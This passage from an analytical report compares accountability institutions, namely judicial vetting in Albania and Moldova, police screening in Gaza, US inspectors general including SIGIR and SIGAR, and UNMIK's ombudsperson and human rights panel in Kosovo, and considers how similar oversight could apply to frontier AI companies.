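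The evidence that trust has risen is encouraging but thin. In surveys reported by the Commission, 50 percent of the public rated the independence of Albania's courts as fairly or very good in 2026, up from 47 percent a year earlier. Among companies, the share rose from 40 to 69 percent. The vetting commission had finished its first-instance decisions by late 2025, so vetting is unlikely to explain such a large rise among companies in a single year. The surveys also do not measure bribery.

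Prosecutions provide better evidence. The same reforms created a special anti-corruption structure, SPAK, whose prosecutors had to pass vetting, and the Commission credits it with a solid record of investigating and convicting senior officials. Vetting may have made this possible by removing people who would have blocked the cases, but SPAK also had new powers and its own investigators, so its record cannot be attributed to vetting alone. Puka (2026) adds that SPAK is too small to have strengthened the wider prosecution system. The Commission's favourable judgment needs some caution, because the Commission led the monitoring operation and supported Albania's side before the Strasbourg court. More independent observers are less enthusiastic. Afrim Krasniqi of the Institute for Political Studies told BIRN that the courts work better than before 2016 but fall far short of what the reformers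 promised. Skëndaj also sees improvement but says corruption still affects the courts.

The main objection to vetting is that it left the courts short of judges. The Constitutional Court lost its quorum in 2018 and could not decide cases for more than two years. The Supreme Court also lost nearly all its judges, and its backlog grew to more than 30,000 cases. New judges take years to train. In 2025 the judicial council appointed 42 judges and the prosecutors' council 26 prosecutors, and the European Commission (2025) noted that appointments were reducing vacancies in the lower courts. By 2026 the backlog had fallen somewhat, but persistent vacancies made it difficult to assign cases at random, which is a basic protection against someone choosing a friendly judge. Mërtiri says that trial and appeal courts are still examining cases more than ten years old. Long delays may also create new opportunities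 for bribery, since people will pay to have their case heard sooner.

At a conference in June 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Albana Koçiu conceded that vetting had brought delays and had a "real cost", but said doing nothing would have been worse, according to Java News' *Vettingu, ambasadori Gonzato* (2026). This is a fair answer to anyone who wanted to keep the old judges, since a court that quickly rules for whoever pays does not serve the public either. But it does not explain why Albania had so few replacements ready. Krasniqi blames the reform's designers for not considering the shortage of qualified people. They could have expanded judicial training before the first dismissals, or vetted the highest courts in stages so that each kept a quorum.

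To stop the same problems from returning, Albania now applies similar checks to appointments and promotions, but the Commission reports that the responsible bodies lack the resources to carry them out to the same standard as the vetting. The High Justice Inspector, who investigates misconduct by judges and prosecutors, had only 10 of 20 inspectors in post.

### Moldova's smaller start

Moldova could learn from Albania's experience and began with a much smaller group. In 2022 it started vetting candidates for the councils that appoint and discipline judges and prosecutors. Councils run by honest people could then be trusted to oversee the vetting of everyone else. The vetting commission had three Moldovan members chosen by parliament and three members proposed by foreign donors. It could fail a candidate over "serious doubts" about integrity that the candidate had not dispelled, a standard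 similar to the one Ukraine's foreign experts used.

Only five of the 28 judges who sought seats on the judicial council passed vetting at first, too few to fill the six seats reserved for judges. In August 2023 a special panel of the Supreme Court upheld appeals by 21 failed candidates for the two councils, and the commission had to re-examine those candidates. The appeals delayed the reform, but they also provided a real check on vetting decisions, which Bosnia's police officers never had.

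Parliament then extended vetting to senior judges and chief prosecutors. Although Moldova started with the most senior posts, it still had vacancies, because most of the Supreme Court's judges resigned in early 2023 before they were vetted. A smaller programme reduces the number of replacements a country needs, but officials can still resign before they are investigated.

### Screening recruits for Gaza's police

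The vetters in Gaza are screening recruits for a new police force, so they do not have to remove anyone from office. In February 2026 the National Committee for the Administration of Gaza, a group of Palestinian technocrats under the Board of Peace, invited applications for about 5,000 police posts. The National's *Young Palestinians join the long queue to sign up* (2026) reports that applicants had to be Gaza residents aged 18 to 35 with no criminal record. The online form had questions about their health and any experience in policing or security, but none about their skills or reasons for applying. With unemployment at 80 percent, the committee received 55,000 applications within days.

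By September there were 283,000 applications, and roughly 16,500 people, or about 6 percent, had passed the screening. Board officials said it had involved Israel, the committee and countries represented at a US-controlled base in southern Israel, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel barring recruits it vetted for Gaza police from leaving Strip*. In July a Board official had said that the committee did the screening, with support from the stabilisation force and information from parties he did not name, according to Al Jazeera's *إعلام إسرائيلي* (2026). Because these accounts differ, it is unclear who had the final say. The low pass rate does not show that the other applicants were dangerous, since there were far more of them than the force could employ.

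The only criterion the officials have described publicly is that recruits have no links to terrorism. This has to be checked, but it doesn't show whether a recruit will treat prisoners properly or refuse bribes. Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, has good intelligence on Hamas, but Israel is a party to the conflict and has its own interests in who polices Gaza. The National listed the steps as filtering, interviews, training and selection, and did not mention an appeal. A rejected applicant may never learn whether the reason was a lack of vacancies, a cousin in Hamas or being mistaken for someone with a similar name.

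Recruits who passed vetting still could not start work. In February the committee's head, Ali Shaath, promised 5,000 police in Gaza within 60 days, according to JNS's *Shaath* (2026). The recruits were to train in Egypt, but as of 3 December the Israeli government had not approved their departure. The Board also wants a guarantee that they can return. *Israel refusing US demand to greenlight Palestinian police force for Gaza* (Rosenberg, 2026) cites an Israeli broadcaster's report that the Shin Bet cleared about 4,000 recruits in September. That figure is far below the Board's 16,500, perhaps because it covers only those chosen to form the core of the force.

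In October, Israel held that there could be no police force until Hamas had disarmed completely. The Board replies that Hamas will not disarm until another force can take over, and a Board official accused Israel of prolonging the presence of armed Hamas police. Whichever side is right, Israel has been able to block the recruits twice, first by rejecting individuals and then by refusing to let the approved ones travel.

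Some Israelis doubt that screening can work in Gaza at all. Meir Ben-Shabbat, a former national security adviser, told Lappin in *Will Israel be able to screen future Gazan police officers?* that recruits who pass could still switch their loyalty to Hamas as soon as they start work. He is right that a check at recruitment cannot predict how police officers, or judges, will behave later. The usual remedy is to keep checking people while they hold the job. SPAK's prosecutors, for example, must accept monitoring of their bank accounts and communications. The Gaza committee promises "continuous monitoring and accountability" for its police, but has not yet explained who will do it.

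### Vetting the vetters

Albania paid less attention to the people doing the vetting. Krasniqi says that the authorities chose members of the commission and Appeal Chamber under time pressure, without properly examining their qualifications. According to a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, anyone previously dismissed from office for misconduct was ineligible for either body. But Luan Daci, who joined the Appeal Chamber, had lost an earlier post as a judge. An Albanian court convicted him of falsifying his application, and he left the chamber in December 2021. In 2024 a court convicted another member, Artan Hajdari, of concealing income and assets, the kind of conduct for which the chamber had been dismissing judges.

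In *Besnik Cani v. Albania* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found that Albania had violated a prosecutor's right to a fair trial because Daci had sat on the panel that dismissed him. An unqualified reviewer can therefore put at risk every decision he helped make, including the correct ones. Checking Daci's employment history before appointing him would have taken much less effort.

Overseers need different checks from the officials they examine, because some of the main risks come from the overseers' own ties to the institution under review. An oversight body can require its members to declare shares, debts, family ties and job offers, and to withdraw from any case where they have an interest. Someone has to check these declarations against company registers and tax records, as Albania's commission did for judges. Members also need to keep their declarations up to date, since they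 may be offered a job during an investigation.

In a new industry, excluding everyone who has worked for one of the companies would leave the oversight body without expertise. A better rule would bar new inspectors from reviewing a former employer for a year or two, and bar all inspectors from negotiating a job with a company while inspecting it. Former employees of AI developers may also hold shares worth more than many years of a public salary. They could sell the shares before starting work, but this is difficult if the company is private and restricts sales. Those who can't sell could still inspect other developers, but a finding against a competitor might make their own shares more valuable, so work on common standards may suit them better.

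Some overseers also need a security clearance to read classified material. This can let the government under review veto its own reviewers, because it could refuse a critic a clearance and cite secret reasons. AI companies have a similar power when an outside assessor's staff need their approval. *Security Vetting of Judges and Lessons from One Albanian Case* discusses how Croatia's Constitutional Court abolished periodic security vetting of judges. In the United States, members of Congress don't need a clearance, but their staff do. Where an exemption would be too risky, an agency outside the institution under review can do the screening, with a deadline for each decision and an appeal to a judge who can read the secret file.

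## Inspectors general

Some officials who pass vetting will still misuse their positions. An inspector general works inside an institution to look for such misuse, by auditing its programmes and investigating its staff, and also reports to someone outside it. The United States developed the best-known version of the office for its own government, then introduced it in Iraq during the occupation.

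### The Inspector General Act of 1978

In the 1970s congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and weaknesses in its own audit units. Congress gave the department an inspector general in 1976. Two years later it passed the Inspector General Act, which initially created twelve of these posts across the federal government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), the Senate committee behind the Act wanted to end the conflict of interest that arises when auditors work for the person whose programmes they audit. By July 2026 there were 70 statutory inspectors general.

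An inspector general works inside the agency, under the "general supervision" of its head. But the head cannot stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena, according to the text of the Act published by the housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG), except at some agencies for national security reasons. Inspectors general hire their own staff and have direct access to the agency's records. They also take complaints from employees, whose identity they have to protect.

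Inspectors general can subpoena records from contractors and other outsiders. This power, now in *Title 5* of the US Code, covers documents. Most inspectors general cannot compel testimony, so an official who has resigned can decline an interview. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *IG Subpoena Authority Act* (2018) recommended a bill to add testimony, but the Congressional Research Service's 2026 list of general powers still mentions only information and documents.

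Many findings reach Congress through the head of the agency, who can comment on them but not edit them. Twice a year the inspector general gives the head a report on the office's work, including recommendations the agency has not carried out, and the head has 30 days to send it to Congress. The inspector general reports "particularly serious or flagrant problems" to the head immediately, and the head must forward the report to Congress within seven days, a procedure known as the "seven-day letter". Most inspectors general must also post their audits and recommendations online within three days of giving the agency the final version.

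Inspectors general can only recommend changes to an agency, whose head decides whether to make them. If they have reasonable grounds to suspect a federal crime, *Title 5* requires them to tell the Attorney General, whose prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Leaving these decisions to others keeps inspectors general from becoming responsible for the decisions they audit, the way Liberia's foreign financial controllers did when they co-signed payments, but it also means that a correct finding may have no effect.

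### From a complaint to a remedy

In late 2013 Sam Foote, a doctor at the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, told the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs that the hospital was hiding how long patients waited for appointments. After months without a public result, Foote went to Congress and the press, and the story became national news in April 2014. Many complaints stall at this stage because inspectors general receive far more than they can investigate.

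The office moved faster once Congress was watching. It had a right to the hospital's scheduling records, and on 28 May it reported that about 1,700 veterans were waiting for a doctor but were not on any official waiting list. The average wait in a sample of patients was 115 days, while the hospital had reported 24. The department's head, Eric Shinseki, resigned two days later. In August Congress passed a law that paid for private care for veterans who faced long waits.

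Agencies usually see a draft report to correct errors, which also lets them argue for softer wording. The final Phoenix report said that investigators could not "conclusively assert" that delays had caused deaths. That sentence was not in the first draft the department received, and some members of Congress suspected that officials had asked for it. The acting inspector general, Richard Griffin, said his own staff had added it.

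The department accepted the report's 24 recommendations, but only the department could carry them out. An agency can agree to a recommendation and then delay acting on it, or rewrite a procedure that staff continue to ignore. The Congressional Research Service's examples of inspectors' work include a 2017 audit of waiting times at veterans' hospitals in another region, three years after the scandal.

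Complaints can also fail to reach inspectors general. In September 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council through which inspectors general share training, standards and websites. The council had to shut down for over a month, which took its database of reports and several websites for reporting fraud offline.

### Order 57 and Iraq's ministries

In Iraq, the Coalition Provisional Authority copied much of the American model. Its *Establishing Inspectors General in Iraqi Ministries* describes "independent and objective units" that would audit and investigate the ministries, wording taken almost directly from the 1978 Act. The covering memo's author aimed for full operation by the end of February 2004, and asked the officials dealing with each ministry to satisfy themselves about the candidate and raise any concerns before the author confirmed the appointment.

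Paul Bremer, the head of the Authority, signed Order 57 that February. It put an inspector general in every ministry for a five-year term. Bremer had the power to make the first appointments, and Iraq's prime ministers took over after the Authority closed in June.

Iraq's Board of Supreme Audit dated from 1927, and in April 2004 Bremer re-established it as an independent institution through Order 77, reproduced in the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Board of Supreme Audit* (2004). He had also authorised a new Commission on Public Integrity to investigate corruption. Three bodies could therefore examine the same suspicious contract. The Board audited the ministry from outside, the inspector general audited it from inside, and the Commission could investigate whoever had signed the contract. This overlap might have given Iraqis some protection if one body failed, but it also allowed each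 body to leave difficult cases to the others or quarrel over who should handle them.

The Americans could not reproduce in Iraq the congressional oversight that supports inspectors general in the United States, where they report to legislators who often belong to a rival party and who decide the agency's budget. Iraq's main parties divided the ministries among themselves, so when an inspector general accused a minister, the people who could have acted on the report were often the minister's allies. In 2008 the government of Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki dismissed several inspectors general.

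The offices also suffered from their foreign origin. When the occupation ended, Boorstin, of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, complained that its 947 pages of orders would restrict the new government, although he counted the inspectors general among the positive steps. Iraqi legislators began trying to abolish the offices in 2015, according to 1001 Iraqi Thoughts, a website that opposed the idea. In March 2019 parliament voted preliminarily to close them. Al-Monitor's *Will Iraq close all inspectors general offices?* (2019) reported fears that this would allow more corruption.

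Parliament passed the final law that October, the same month mass protests against corruption began. Amwaj.media reports that some legislators considered the offices unconstitutional because inspectors general ranked as deputy ministers, whose appointments needed parliament's approval. President Barham Salih, who ratified the law, cited "administrative acrimony", double standards and the futility of the offices. The offices' files and assets went to the Integrity Commission.

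The legislators had a point about appointments, but they could have solved the problem by voting on each inspector general. The charge that the offices were futile is harder to answer, since corruption had remained severe for fifteen years. Even so, closing them removed the auditors who worked in the ministries every day, and the Integrity Commission had to take on their unfinished cases.

### The special inspectors general for Iraq and Afghanistan

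The Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation authority in Iraq, had replaced an earlier American reconstruction office by June 2003 (Halchin 2006, *The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA)*). Congress created an inspector general for it that November. Stuart Bowen took office in January 2004, five months before the Authority closed. Congress then continued his office as the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR) to track the American money that other agencies were still spending.

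In 2008 Congress created a similar office for Afghanistan, known as SIGAR. Ordinary inspectors general each examine one agency. The Pentagon's, for example, could look at how the military trained the Afghan air force, but not at what the State Department spent on the police. SIGAR could follow reconstruction money through every agency, and it belonged to none of them, so no agency head could cancel its work.

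| | SIGIR | SIGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Created | November 2003, under another name | January 2008 |
| Closed | Autumn 2013 | 31 January 2026 |
| US reconstruction money | About $60 billion | $148.2 billion |
| Staff at its largest | Somewhat over 100 | About 200 |
| Cost of the office | More than $200 million | Less than $800 million |
| Its estimate of waste | At least $8 billion | $26.0 to $29.2 billion, including fraud and abuse |
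| Savings it claimed | About $1.8 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Criminal convictions | More than 80 | 171 |

SIGAR's own cost is uncertain because its published figure of $0.8 billion also covers work on Afghanistan by the inspectors general of the State Department and USAID. Even if SIGAR spent the full amount, it claimed to have saved several times as much.

SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) attributes $2.5 billion of the savings to audits and inspections and $2.1 billion to investigations. The investigations figure includes more than $400 million that SIGAR expected from a recent prosecution whose financial penalties were still pending. Much of the audit figure comes from plans that the Pentagon cancelled or reduced, such as $600 million of permanent buildings for Afghan forces. The Pentagon could then spend the money on something else, so taxpayers did not necessarily get it back.

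In financial audits covering about $10 billion of spending, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) questioned $541 million. US agencies agreed to recover $35 million of that, about 7 percent. Some contractors later produced the missing paperwork, and in other cases the agency had approved the cost in advance. SIGAR had no say in whether the agency demanded repayment, and the contractor could appeal without SIGAR knowing.

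The estimate of waste is mostly a judgement about policy. It includes the entire $7.3 billion cost of programmes against the opium trade, because they appeared to have done little to reduce it. Fraud accounted for only $594 million, or about 2 percent of the total, so an auditor who looked only for fraud would have missed most of it. SIGAR also found that some of the spending had lasting benefits. Of the 90 civilian projects it inspected in late 2024, 78 were working and in use as intended.

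### What changed while the money was being spent

Bowen's best-known audit came too late to affect the money it examined. In January 2005, seven months after the occupation authority closed, he reported that it had lacked adequate controls over $8.8 billion of Iraqi funds, largely oil revenue, that it had passed to Iraqi ministries. One ministry's payroll listed 8,206 guards, but auditors could confirm only 602. Bremer objected that the auditors expected Western accounting in the middle of a war. This is a fair defence of some missing receipts, but the authority could still have checked the number of guards before paying them.

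SIGIR had more influence over the American money, most of which agencies spent after 2004. In 2006, for instance, its inspectors found sewage leaking through ceilings in new buildings at Baghdad's police college, and their findings led to repairs. Later that year Congress passed a defence law with a little-noticed clause that would have closed SIGIR in October 2007. Congress reversed the decision within about two months.

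In Afghanistan too, much of the money came before the overseers were ready. Congress appropriated nearly 40 percent of all reconstruction funds in fiscal years 2009 to 2012, when SIGAR was still building its staff. Its first head, Arnold Fields, resigned in early 2011 after other inspectors general had criticised the quality of SIGAR's work. SIGAR began regular financial audits of contractors only in 2012.

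SIGAR was most effective when it questioned purchases the Pentagon had not yet made. In 2013 it showed that the Pentagon was basing its estimates of the Afghan police's fuel needs on past purchases instead of past consumption, and the Pentagon cut its orders by $94 million. In January 2019 it warned that the Afghan air force could not operate the 159 Black Hawk helicopters the United States planned to buy. A Senate subcommittee recommended a cut that September, and the Pentagon reduced the order to 53. SIGAR claims $463 million in savings from this reduction, though the subcommittee deserves part of the credit.

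SIGAR's warnings about the payroll of the Afghan forces had much less effect. In 2011, and twice in 2015, it reported that personnel records were unreliable, and by 2015 it had found that the United States was paying the salaries of soldiers and police who did not exist. The Pentagon spent $64 million on a new payroll system that did not work as intended, and made at least $232 million in improper payments. The Pentagon kept asking Congress for billions of dollars until the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021. An accurate count of Afghan soldiers might have called the whole strategy into question, whereas a smaller helicopter order caused little embarrassment.

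SIGAR's last acting head, Gene Aloise, told reporters that its quarterly reports had described what was happening but got little attention during a war. "We were just a little blip in this whole room of noise," he said in the Washington Examiner's *US-backed former Afghan government was ‘a white collar criminal enterprise’*. John Sopko, who led SIGAR for more than a decade, criticised the final report for listing audits and investigations instead of concentrating on the main lessons, according to Straight Arrow News' *US spent $145 billion rebuilding Afghanistan*.

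When SIGAR closed, the Pentagon had still not corrected its accounts for the Afghan forces. The Pentagon's own inspector general had found in 2023 that the accounts were wrong, and SIGAR estimated that they overstated spending by $2.9 billion to $9.1 billion. SIGAR's website is offline, but the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, has posted a copy of the final report.

### The dismissals of January 2025

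On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. The Congressional Research Service puts the number removed early in the term at 18. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale" for each dismissal, but he gave no notice. Congress had strengthened this rule in 2022, after disputes over dismissals by Barack Obama and by Trump in his first term. Trump told reporters that "some people thought that some were unfair" and called the dismissals "a very standard thing to do".

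Several of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, agreed that Trump had broken the law, but she did not order their reinstatement. She reasoned that he could give the required notice, wait 30 days and lawfully dismiss them again. The ruling was on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before deciding the case. The Congressional Research Service's account, updated in August 2026, records no reinstatement.

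The notice rule could therefore have kept each inspector general in office for at most 30 more days. It gives Congress time to object but does not require its approval. Protection from dismissal without cause would be stronger, though *Trump v. Slaughter* may prevent Congress from granting it. Opponents also argue that such protection would make poor performers hard to remove.

Many of the offices lacked a permanent head through 2025 and 2026. Inspectors general disagree about how much this matters. Acting heads have the same powers and are often career staff who value their independence, but one who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to avoid angering the agency. Some offices now also have political appointees in management, which was rare before. Staff cuts may have done as much damage as the dismissals. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies government, found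 that some inspectors general published far fewer reports than usual in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year.

### An inspector general for an AI company

An inspector general could work inside a company. Amtrak, the US passenger railway, is a corporation and has had one under the Inspector General Act since the 1980s. But Amtrak depends on public money, so Congress has a reason to read the reports and a way to respond. The rest of this discussion analyzes how the office might work at a frontier AI developer and does not describe a published proposal.

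The main advantage of an inspector general would be access to the company's internal records, including files that an outsider would not know to request. Engineers could also bring complaints to someone who understood their work and had a duty to protect their identity. However, an inspector general would be on the company's payroll, unlike the resident inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator stations at power plants.

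A company could abolish a voluntary office as easily as it could drop any other pledge, so a statute would have to require the post, set a minimum budget and guarantee access to records. It could also bar the company from dismissing the inspector general without an outside body's consent. *Slaughter* would probably not prevent this, because the inspector general would be a private employee with no government powers. Federal bodies run by a board need the written agreement of two-thirds of its members to remove an inspector general, but the same rule would offer little protection in a company whose founder chooses the directors.

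Congress would be the hardest part of the inspector general system to replace. It created the federal inspectors general, funds many of them separately from their agencies, and can question an agency's head or cut the agency's budget if a report goes unanswered. A company's board of directors could receive reports, but it shares the company's interest in releasing products. A legislative committee could hold hearings, but it does not control the company's income. Publishing every report in full would reveal trade secrets and possibly unfixed security weaknesses.

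The best substitute would be a regulator with the power to demand answers, inspect the company and delay a release. It would receive the reports unedited, keep technical secrets from rival companies, and send the legislature a summary that omits those secrets. Iraq's experience suggests that an office with all the statutory powers of its American counterpart could still achieve little if the recipients of its reports did not want to act. An AI regulator might also be reluctant to act, particularly if the government regarded the company as a national champion.

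The seven-day letter would need a shorter deadline in emergencies, because an AI system that is already attacking other people's computers can do most of its damage within hours. In those cases, the inspector general could alert the regulator and the chief executive at the same time. Seven days might still suit slower problems, such as a safety team without enough staff to finish its tests.

A greater difficulty would be judging whether an AI company's safety policy is good enough. An inspector general could check whether the company had followed its policy, much as SIGAR could compare an invoice with a contract, but assessing the policy itself is much harder. Critics already complain that federal inspectors general concentrate on compliance. The Partnership for Public Service compares this to counting how many people attend a job training programme without asking how many find work. At an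 AI company, the equivalent mistake would be to count safety tests without asking whether they could detect a dangerous ability. An inspector general would need researchers who could design and run their own tests.

The company might want those researchers to help write its safety procedures, since they would know a lot about what goes wrong. The Congressional Research Service warns that inspectors general who help design anti-fraud systems in government may later have to criticise them. To avoid the same problem, the researchers could explain what they had found and let the company's own staff design the solution.

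An inspector general who can only recommend may be too weak when a mistake is irreversible. The Pentagon could cancel a helicopter order after SIGAR's warning, but a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied its published files. The law could require the chief executive to answer every serious finding in writing before a release, and allow the regulator to delay the release if the answer is inadequate. Because the inspector general would not have made the decision, they could still investigate it afterwards.

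## Internal panels and external ombudspersons: the record in Kosovo

Inspectors general mostly look for waste and misconduct on behalf of whoever funds an institution. People harmed by the institution need a body that will take up their complaints. Kosovo had two such bodies under UNMIK. The Ombudsperson could take complaints against the mission until the mission removed that power in 2006, and the Human Rights Advisory Panel met from 2007 until 2016. Marek Antoni Nowicki was the ombudsperson until the end of 2005 and later presided over the panel, so the difference in the two bodies' results probably had little to do with his character.

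UNMIK regulations established both the Ombudsperson and the panel, so neither was strictly external. But the Ombudsperson worked outside the mission and had its own field offices, while the panel worked inside UNMIK's compound with UNMIK staff.

### The Ombudsperson

The Ombudsperson Institution could investigate UNMIK's administration, KFOR troops and the international police, and it could visit people in detention. Human Rights Watch's *Current Accountability Arrangements in Kosovo* describes how the institution opened offices across the territory and held "open days" in remote areas, where people could complain in person. A Council of Europe committee on minorities called the institution "the most accessible option for alleged victims of discrimination".

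The Ombudsperson could only recommend changes, but UNMIK acted on some complaints. It usually dealt promptly with those about slow decisions or unanswered letters, and was less responsive to those about its political decisions. For example, UNMIK had to approve property sales in certain areas, to make sure that nobody was forcing Serbs to sell. Serb sellers and Albanian buyers both objected to the rule, and UNMIK replied to the Ombudsperson late or not at all.

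Nowicki explained the underlying problem to a Council of Europe committee in March 2004. He reported violations to the head of UNMIK, who also ultimately supervised the officials responsible for them.

By 2006 most people involved agreed that the Ombudsperson Institution should pass to local leadership. UNMIK used the handover to end the institution's authority over international bodies. The institution could continue existing cases against UNMIK only by agreement with the head of the mission, and it lost its authority over KFOR altogether.

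### Designing the panel

The Venice Commission had proposed an advisory panel of three independent experts in October 2004, when the Ombudsperson still had full powers. Under its plan, a complainant could go to the panel if the Ombudsperson found a violation and UNMIK did not accept responsibility. UNMIK would promise in advance to accept the panel's findings unless the head of the mission decided that extraordinary reasons made this impossible, and he would have to publish those reasons.

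The Human Rights Advisory Panel's final report recounts the argument that followed inside UNMIK. The mission's principal deputy head opposed any new form of judicial review and pointed out that the Secretary-General had waived staff immunity in a significant number of cases. UNMIK's legal adviser was more sympathetic, but he thought UN headquarters would accept only an advisory body. The OSCE, a European security organisation whose Kosovo mission was formally part of UNMIK, warned that such a body would mostly duplicate the Ombudsperson. The OSCE suggested that the panel's views take effect automatically after a set time unless the head of UNMIK intervened and published his reasons.

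This proposal would have made inaction count as acceptance, but UNMIK did not adopt it. Under Regulation 2006/12, which the head of UNMIK signed on 23 March 2006, he had "exclusive authority and discretion" over whether to act on the panel's findings. He also appointed its members, although the president of the European Court of Human Rights proposed them. The panel could only request witnesses and documents, because UN lawyers in New York had objected to any power to compel them. The head of UNMIK could weigh the mission's own interests before agreeing to a request.

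The panel could consider only violations that happened or continued after 23 April 2005. This excluded most complaints about UNMIK's first six years, including its failure to contain the riots of March 2004, in which 19 people died. The panel was supposed to supplement the Ombudsperson, but it replaced the Ombudsperson instead because UNMIK had just narrowed that office's mandate.

### A late start and a new set of rules

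UNMIK had not included the panel in its 2006–07 budget. It appointed the members in January 2007, but they did not meet until November, with one executive officer and one assistant to support them. Because of the delay, some people lost their only chance to complain. They had to apply within six months of a final decision by any other available body. For one man, Demirović, that period ended in May 2007, before the panel had held a session, and the panel had to reject his complaint.

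Staffing remained a problem for years. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights lent the panel a lawyer for two months and paid the whole cost, because UNMIK declined to share it. Sweden later offered to fund another lawyer, but UNMIK said it could not accept the money, so the UN's development agency employed her instead. The panel also asked for an office that the public could enter freely, but the head of UNMIK refused.

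A more serious conflict began when the panel planned a public hearing on the police shootings of February 2007. The head of UNMIK objected to holding it in a courthouse, because people might think "that a court is sitting over UNMIK". The EU mission offered its auditorium but withdrew the offer a few days before the hearing. In March 2009 the panel held a closed hearing in its own office, a container at UNMIK headquarters. The head of UNMIK disliked even this hearing and announced he would change the rules.

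His directive of 17 October 2009 made several changes:

- The panel had to reject any complaint that was, or might become, the subject of the UN's own process for injury and damage claims.
- If a new question arose about whether a complaint was admissible, the panel had to stop considering its substance until it had settled the question.
- The panel could decide nothing while one of its three seats was vacant.
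- It could accept no complaints after 31 March 2010.
- Public hearings had to look non-adversarial, including in their seating arrangements.

One seat was already vacant, so the panel could not issue decisions until a new member arrived in February 2010. The panel never held a public hearing, and it later estimated that the new rules on admissibility may have added two or three years to its work.

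UNMIK justified the deadline by citing its shrinking role in Kosovo after the declaration of independence in 2008. This was a reason to plan for the panel's closure, but it does not explain why a claim that someone might file later should block a complaint.

### What the panel found

The panel counted 527 complaints, although its yearly figures add up to 524. About two-thirds arrived in 2009. Around half of all complaints concerned people who had disappeared or died violently between 1998 and 2000, and Serb families filed nearly all of those. The panel could only speculate about why so few Albanians applied, but publicity may be part of the reason. The panel's staff had met an association of victims' families in Serbia in November 2008, while the Albanian version of its television announcement was never broadcast.

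The killings were too old for the panel to consider. But human rights law also obliges the authorities to investigate suspicious deaths, and the panel reasoned that a failure to do so continues until there is an effective investigation. It could therefore examine what UNMIK's police and prosecutors had failed to do after April 2005. It accepted 248 of these complaints and found a violation of the right to life in 233 of them.

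Another large group of complaints concerned abandoned property. In 2004, people who had fled Kosovo filed more than 17,000 claims for damage to their homes and land. UNMIK's justice department asked the courts to suspend all of them and did not withdraw the request for four years. The panel accepted that UNMIK needed time to organise so many cases, but it found that four years without a timetable had denied the claimants access to a court.

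Altogether the panel adopted 335 opinions that found violations and recommended remedies. The table shows UNMIK's response to the main recommendations.

| Recommendation | What UNMIK did |
|---|---|
| Obtain assurances that courts would process the suspended property claims | Sent the EU mission standard letters asking it to monitor the cases |
| Seek the continuation of investigations into killings and disappearances | Wrote to the EU mission, which set up a task force in 2013 but reopened none of the cases and decided to pass them to local authorities |
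| Apologise publicly to the families | Sent complainants a form letter expressing deep regret |
| Pay compensation for distress | Refused, citing a General Assembly resolution of 1998 |
| Work towards a wider reparation programme | Said it was prepared to discuss a mechanism, but did not create one |

The panel concluded that UNMIK had taken no meaningful action on any of its recommendations. This is slightly unfair for the first two, because UNMIK had handed policing and justice to the EU mission in December 2008 and could do little more than write letters. But the UN was still responsible for the apology and the compensation.

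### The Roma families and the lead camps

In June 1999 attackers destroyed the Roma quarter of Mitrovica, a divided mining town in northern Kosovo. About 600 of the people who fled ended up in camps near the Trepça smelter and its waste heaps, where the soil contained high levels of lead. Lead endangers pregnancies and can permanently damage a child's brain. The camps were meant to be temporary, but the families were exposed for more than ten years.

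A group of 138 Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian residents complained to the panel in 2008 that UNMIK had put them on land it knew was contaminated, had not warned them in time and had failed to move them. About half were children. Four complainants said relatives had died of lead poisoning.

The complaint then fell under the 2009 directive, which required the panel to declare it inadmissible because the families had also filed claims with the UN. In July 2011 the UN's chief lawyer rejected those claims on the ground that they amounted to a review of how UNMIK had carried out its mandate. By then the deadline for new complaints had passed, so the families would have had no body to hear their case. In 2012 the panel decided, over UNMIK's objections, that people in this position could reopen their original complaints.

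The panel issued its opinion in February 2016, four months before it closed. It found that UNMIK had known early on about the danger to children and pregnant women but had failed to carry out the most important protective measures recommended by the World Health Organization, or had carried them out only briefly. UNMIK did not test residents' blood systematically, and treatment for lead poisoning stopped after October 2007.

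UNMIK argued that it could not find a safe site acceptable to everyone involved, and it partly blamed the health crisis on the residents' "unhealthy" way of life. The panel acknowledged UNMIK's difficulties after the war, but saw no evidence that these had prevented a move for so long. It considered the lifestyle argument racially prejudiced and contrary to the scientific evidence.

The panel recommended a public apology and compensation for financial loss and suffering. In May 2017 Secretary-General António Guterres expressed "profound regret" and announced a voluntary trust fund for projects to help the affected communities. The fund did not compensate individual victims, and member states gave it almost no money.

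### Why the panel called the process a failure

The panel wrote much more angrily in its last annual report than in the final report it published around the same time. According to Prishtina Insight's *UN panel admits ‘total failure’ at holding Kosovo mission accountable* (2016), the panel called the process a "total failure" and a "sham", and apologised to the complainants for its own part in it. It argued that UNMIK had victimised them twice, first by violating their rights and then by encouraging them to trust a procedure that gave them nothing.

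In its final report, the panel takes more pride in its legal work, which applied human rights treaties to a UN mission in unusual detail, than in its record on remedies. Families received an official finding that UNMIK had failed them, which some may have valued. But most had asked for an investigation, and a coordinator of the missing people's families told a Serbian newspaper that investigating the crimes would be the only real apology.

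UNMIK's spokesman replied that the mission valued the panel's work and had given it appropriate consideration. But Jennifer Brush, a former deputy head of UNMIK, told Prishtina Insight that the arrangement "did not work" and that she would never encourage a UN mission to take on such responsibilities again. She added that UNMIK no longer had the authority to help the families.

### The EU mission's panel

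EULEX, the EU mission that took over policing and justice, also had an internal complaints body, the Human Rights Review Panel. The EU established the panel in October 2009, and it began taking complaints in 2010, about a year and a half after EULEX became fully operational. UNMIK's panel began taking complaints more than eight years after that mission started.

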